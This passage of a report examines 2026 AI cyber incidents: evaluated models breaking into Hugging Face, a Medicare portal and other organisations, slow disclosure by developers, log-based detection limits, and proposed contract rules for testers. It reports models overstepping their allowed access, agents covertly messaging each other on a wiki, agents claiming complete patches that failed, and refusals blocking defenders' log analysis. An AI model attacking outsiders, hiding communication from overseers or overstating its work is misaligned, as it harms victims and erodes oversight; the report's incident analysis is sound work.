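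These dates are rough because the estimate rests on two recent open-weight models, and other developers might take longer to match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described as a leap in ability. But when it expanded Project Glasswing, Anthropic wrote that cheap, fast models with powerful cyber capabilities were "around the corner". Happe and colleagues report that autonomous penetration testing required closed models until recently, but that newer research suggests small models can compete with them.

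Most of the controls don't work on an open-weight model, because there is no application to refuse, no central log to inspect and no account to suspend. A developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but a capable user can remove that training from her own copy. Happe and colleagues point out that it takes far less money to start using a language model for attacks than to set up a biological laboratory. Restricting a chatbot's help with biology may remain useful after similar models are public, because an attacker would still have to do the laboratory work, whereas in cyber security the model may be able to do most of the work itself.

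The best answer to this objection is that a few months can be valuable. Anthropic said it created Glasswing because such abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people who did not care about safety, and defenders should use them first. Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 software flaws between April and July. Finding a flaw does not repair it, but if maintainers fix it and users install the patch before a comparable open-weight model appears, people with that model can no longer exploit the flaw.

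If the purpose of verified access is a head start, slow screening wastes part of it. A two-week review uses up about an eighth of a four-month lead, and a six-week review more than a third. Refusals can waste it too. An independent researcher whom Anthropic refuses can download an open-weight model a few months later and do the same work without oversight, but the software she would have helped repair stays vulnerable in the meantime.

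The restrictions should also loosen as each model ages. OpenAI's rules already resemble this approach. Daybreak Blue users get fewer refusals on GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, while newer models such as GPT-6.2 Sol keep their standard safeguards for everyone without Daybreak Red. OpenAI says it is working on extending Astra's reduced refusals to Blue users. A published schedule would make these changes more predictable. For example, a company could promise to review each restriction after four months and relax it if its own tests showed that a downloadable model could do the same tasks, unless it had evidence that defenders needed more time.

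## 2026: duties to outsiders whose software or systems a test affects

A head start for defenders helps only if the people who can fix a flaw hear about it in time. In 2026, AI models found thousands of flaws in software whose makers had not asked for a test. Models under evaluation also broke into outsiders' computers by mistake. Computer security had long-standing customs for reporting flaws but hardly any for telling people that a test had attacked them. In one case, OpenAI took about a month to tell those affected.

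### Reporting flaws by the thousand

Partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found 5,500 more between April and October. CNA reports that more than 33,000 of them have so far been rated critical or high severity. The data came from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

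The total does not show how many outsiders needed a warning, because partners joined Glasswing largely to check their own software, and a company can quietly fix flaws in its own code. Anthropic's figure of 5,500 flaws is a better guide, because other people maintain most open-source projects. If Anthropic reported those flaws at a steady rate from April 1 to October 6, when it published the figure, and every maintainer used a full 90-day deadline, about 2,600 flaws would be under embargo at any moment. Google's Project Zero reported 376 flaws under its standard deadline in three years.

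At the rediscovery rates in the two 2017 studies, 5.7% to 20% a year, someone else would find roughly 80 to 290 of the 5,500 secret flaws within 90 days. The real number is probably higher, because the studies predate AI models that can search for flaws.

AI developers have chosen different deadlines for disclosing flaws they find in other people's software. OpenAI's policy, published in June 2025, has no fixed timetable. Anthropic's policy for flaws found by Claude gives maintainers 90 days by default, and normally holds back technical details for about 45 days after a patch so that users can install it. Project Zero kept its 90-day deadline, but in July 2025 it began announcing, within a week of each report, which product had a flaw and when the deadline would expire. Google applied the same rule to Big Sleep, its AI system for finding bugs. An open-ended timetable is easier on overworked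 volunteer maintainers, but it recreates the problem that led CERT/CC to set a deadline in 2000.

In April, Anthropic also published cryptographic fingerprints of some of its unpublished reports, to prove that it had the findings without revealing them. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a document. It doesn't disclose the text, but it lets anyone confirm later that the document hasn't changed. When Anthropic published the fingerprints, more than 99% of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched.

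Maintainers were already struggling to handle bug reports. In January 2026 Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, announced the end of its bug bounty after a flood of worthless submissions, many of them written with AI. Verified reports waste less time, but someone still has to fix each flaw. A volunteer who receives 60 valid reports at once has to fix two every three days to finish within 90 days. The finder could help by sending a patch with each report, if AI models can write patches that work.

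### A benchmark made of nonpublic flaws

Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, had AI agents attack and repair five pieces of software. The flaws in the software were not public, which made it less likely that a model had seen the answers in training. Four of the five had real flaws that the researchers had investigated, and the fifth was a constructed example. The researchers reported the real flaws privately, and some remained unpatched during the tests.

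The researchers published anonymised scores and the scripts used to analyse them. They withheld the targets' names, the private code, the attack instructions, the patches and the agents' logs, and replaced each target's type of weakness with a group number. Readers can recompute the tables but can't rerun the tests unless they apply for controlled access, a drawback the researchers acknowledge.

Heldt and colleagues say they are withholding the material until coordinated disclosure is complete, but they give no date. Withholding it is careful but creates a conflict of interest. The benchmark is most useful while the flaws stay unpublished, whereas users of the software want a warning and a quick repair. The researchers also accessed the models through hosted services, so their requests may have given several AI companies details of unrepaired flaws.

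The results give maintainers reason to distrust patches written by AI. After a change had stopped the original attack, another attack succeeded in 92 of 524 test intervals, or about 18%. Some intervals covered unfinished work and many were related, so the 18% is not the failure rate of finished patches. But in nine of the 12 scored cases where an agent claimed a complete repair of a nonpublic flaw, the patch did not earn full marks. A finder who publishes a flaw as soon as such a patch is released could expose users to a variant of the attack that the patch doesn't stop.

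### Hugging Face and the search it started

In July, a cyber evaluation at OpenAI created both kinds of duty. OpenAI's models found flaws in Artifactory, a product of the software company JFrog, and attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face. OpenAI handled the flaws in the usual way, by telling JFrog about them. Willison (2026) points out in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that JFrog's release notes for a repaired version credit OpenAI with eight of the flaws.

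Hugging Face should have heard sooner who was responsible for the attack. The intrusion happened over the weekend of July 11, and the last action listed in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* is from July 13. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, Hugging Face said that an autonomous AI system had attacked it and that it had told law enforcement, but it didn't know who was responsible.

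OpenAI also didn't know at first that its models were behind the attack. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) uses a talk by OpenAI to reconstruct what happened. On July 20 OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials found in an internal investigation. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the intruder had used them, and OpenAI then realised that the intruder was its own models. OpenAI (2026) announced this the next day. It later said that its models had also used accounts on four other services during the attack, and that it was notifying the owners of affected services directly.

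The announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began its search on July 23 and stopped all cyber evaluations the same day. It went through 141,006 evaluation runs and by July 24 had found that models had broken into three organisations, the earliest in April. In the worst incident, a model gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. On July 27, Anthropic notified the organisations and Irregular, the contractor whose test environment the models had used. It had still not managed to reach one of the three when it published its account on July 30.

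Irregular warned OpenAI on July 29, two days after hearing from Anthropic. OpenAI's models had also attacked a real website in the contractor's environment, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed this on August 4. Meta also reported a case, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). One company's public admission therefore helped reveal several others' incidents within about two weeks, a strong argument for making such admissions quickly.

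### One faulty scenario, several clients

In Irregular's tests, the models attacked real organisations because they had internet access that they were not supposed to have. Anthropic had told its models in their prompts that they were in a simulation with no internet connection. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies and says that either could have noticed the access by checking connections beforehand or reading the logs more thoroughly.

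Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the disclosures to a single scenario, in which the made-up name of a target company matched a real domain. Irregular's staff had checked the name but missed the match. Because several clients used the scenario, the mistake affected several developers' tests. Irregular also says that clients usually wanted results within 48 to 72 hours, which left little time for checks.

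Testers sometimes deliberately connect a model to the internet because real attackers use the internet. The UK AI Security Institute did so in an evaluation that began on July 25. It recorded 19 events that went beyond the test, two involving an OpenAI model and 17 involving another developer's. The institute's instructions named the systems that the models could attack but did not explain what the models could do on the internet, and the institute thinks this may have contributed to the events. Security monitoring caught the activity on July 28, and staff contained it within about an hour, but the institute did not tell OpenAI until August 3.

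### The Medicare portal

Notification took much longer in the Australian case. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes almost 100 pages of official emails and messages that the government gave to parliament in November. On June 19, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had documented the incident internally by August 12, and it emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare, on September 10.

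The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the vulnerability on September 15. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office heard nine days after the email arrived, and he announced the breach in New York on September 24, Australian time.

OpenAI emailed the agency at the address a bug hunter would use, called the matter a "security vulnerability", and offered evidence and a briefing. The email also disclosed that a model had read internal files and created a test file on the server, which made it notice of a break-in. That address would have been reasonable for reporting a flaw someone had only noticed, but the victim of a break-in needs to start investigating at once. OpenAI should have contacted the agency's security staff directly and kept trying until someone answered.

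The harm seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. That doesn't excuse the delay, because Services Australia couldn't check OpenAI's assessment until it knew about the incident.

Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* noted in September that it was unknown whether the agent was taking part in a test, and the later documents do not settle this. They describe an internal agent without the usual public safeguards, which OpenAI found by reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so it could have been in either kind of run. Its assignment was ordinary research, so even if the run was an evaluation, nothing suggests that it was a test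 of hacking. Rules that apply only to cyber evaluations might not have covered it.

### How long each step took

The table gives the dates in 2026, with the number of days since the previous step in brackets.

| Incident | Event | Developer or tester knew | Outsider told | Developer made it public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three organisations | April for the earliest | July 24 (85 to 114) | July 27 (3), one not reached | July 30 (3) |
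| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August (182 to 242) | Date not public | September 9 (9 to 39 since discovery) |
| OpenAI models at Irregular | Date not public | OpenAI: July 29 | By August 4 (6 or fewer) | August 4 (6 since OpenAI knew) |
| UK AI Security Institute | July 25 at the earliest | July 28 (3 or fewer) | Date not public; OpenAI told August 3 (6) | August 4 (1) |
| Hugging Face | July 11 | OpenAI: July 20 (9) | July 20 (0) | July 21 (1) |
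| Medicare portal | June 19 | By August 12 (54 or fewer) | September 10 (29 or more) | September 24, by Australia (14) |

In most cases, the longest delay came before the developer discovered the incident. Anthropic took up to 16 weeks to discover the earliest of its first three incidents, then three days to contact the victims. For comparison, EU law normally gives a company 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to tell its regulator. The clear exception is the Medicare case, where OpenAI took 29 days after discovery to give notice. It may have needed time to complete a large review, but it could have sent a short warning first and the details later.

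An embargo can make sense for a break-in as well as a software flaw, because the victim may still have a weakness to fix. But an embargo is no reason for the tester to delay telling the victim.

### What the logs revealed

The two organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. Australian government systems had also failed to detect an intrusion, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that investigators would ask why. Apparently, these intrusions came to light only because the developers had records of what their models had done. If Anthropic had deleted evaluation logs after 30 days, as it once planned to do with most user requests, its July review could not have found the April incident.

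Keeping only a sample of the logs would have been little help, because just six of the 141,006 runs involved a break-in. Someone who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six, and would have needed to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance. Irregular adds that the trouble usually began only after hundreds of exchanges, and that ordinary monitoring tools are of limited use because a cyber test consists of behaviour that looks like an attack.

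Even with complete logs, an incident may not be found quickly. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts and examined 9.2 million of them more closely, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The search found a fourth incident that had gone unnoticed from January to August, also in an environment built by the contractor. A smaller developer could hardly afford a search on that scale, so it would need to catch the problem while the test was running.

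Hugging Face used more than 17,000 recorded events to work out what the intruder had touched. It first asked commercial AI models to analyse them, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* identifies the models as Anthropic's Fable 5 and an earlier Opus. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it could run itself. OpenAI afterwards admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme. Access would have been more useful during the attack, so a developer that harms an outsider in a test could offer similar access with its first notice.

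Outsiders' records can also reveal what a developer has not disclosed. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had been leaving messages for one another on a German wiki, whose moderators began deleting the pages in June. The activity stopped soon after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI. Researchers took this as evidence that employees had noticed and shut the agents down, though it is only circumstantial. According to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, the company acknowledged the incident after a Reuters story and said that the industry lacked a clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

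Independent reviewers might have found the wiki messages if they had seen more of the records. OpenAI asked researchers from METR and Redwood Research to examine the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI set the terms, and their review covered only about a week. Anthropic said in July that it was discussing a review that would give METR access to all the transcripts from Anthropic's incidents. Publishing those transcripts is harder because they could show others how to attack the victims. Anthropic planned to release one with light redactions and hold back the rest to protect the organisations involved.

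### New rules for testers

According to The Next Web, Anthropic had resumed its paused cyber evaluations by September, and outside partners had to meet new requirements before they could run unreleased models without safeguards. OpenAI promised in August to review how it agrees on the scope of outside tests, when it allows internet access, when a tester must stop, and whom the tester must notify.

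Irregular disabled the faulty scenario, expanded manual review of what models do during tests, and set up a team to challenge its own assumptions about containment. It also said that every environment needs to be rechecked before each run, because someone may register a domain that matches an invented name after the first check, but it did not say it was already doing this. A recheck would take far less work than the searches that followed the incidents, so clients should insist on it even when they want results in two days.

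Contracts could make this easier to enforce. A commentary in SC Media points out that testing contracts usually require notice only if something goes wrong in the client's own test. It proposes three additions:

- The tester would keep a dated record of each run, including the version of the environment, its network access, the permitted targets and the model's safeguards.
- If the tester later found a serious fault in an environment, it would have to tell every client whose runs had used it, even if the fault came to light in somebody else's test.
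- A client could ask the tester to check its past runs against the faulty setup and report the result.

If a small developer had used Irregular's faulty scenario in May under an ordinary contract, it might have learned of the problem from the news in July and had no way to tell whether its model had attacked anyone. These terms would have required Irregular to notify the developer and identify the runs to check. The terms are one commentator's proposal, and they primarily protect clients. An outsider whose systems a model has attacked has no contract with the tester, so the client's contract would also need to say who notifies the outsider and how soon.

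Governments can impose that duty directly. The Next Web notes that the EU's AI Act already requires reports of serious incidents and that OpenAI has asked Congress to require prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls. After the Medicare breach, Australia set up a taskforce, a rapid review and a forensic investigation involving its signals intelligence agency. In early December 2026, its government was planning AI safety legislation for 2027. Under a law requiring notice within three days of discovery, Services Australia would have been notified almost four weeks earlier. Such a law would not have shortened the nearly eight weeks before OpenAI recorded the breach unless it also required developers to monitor their tests.
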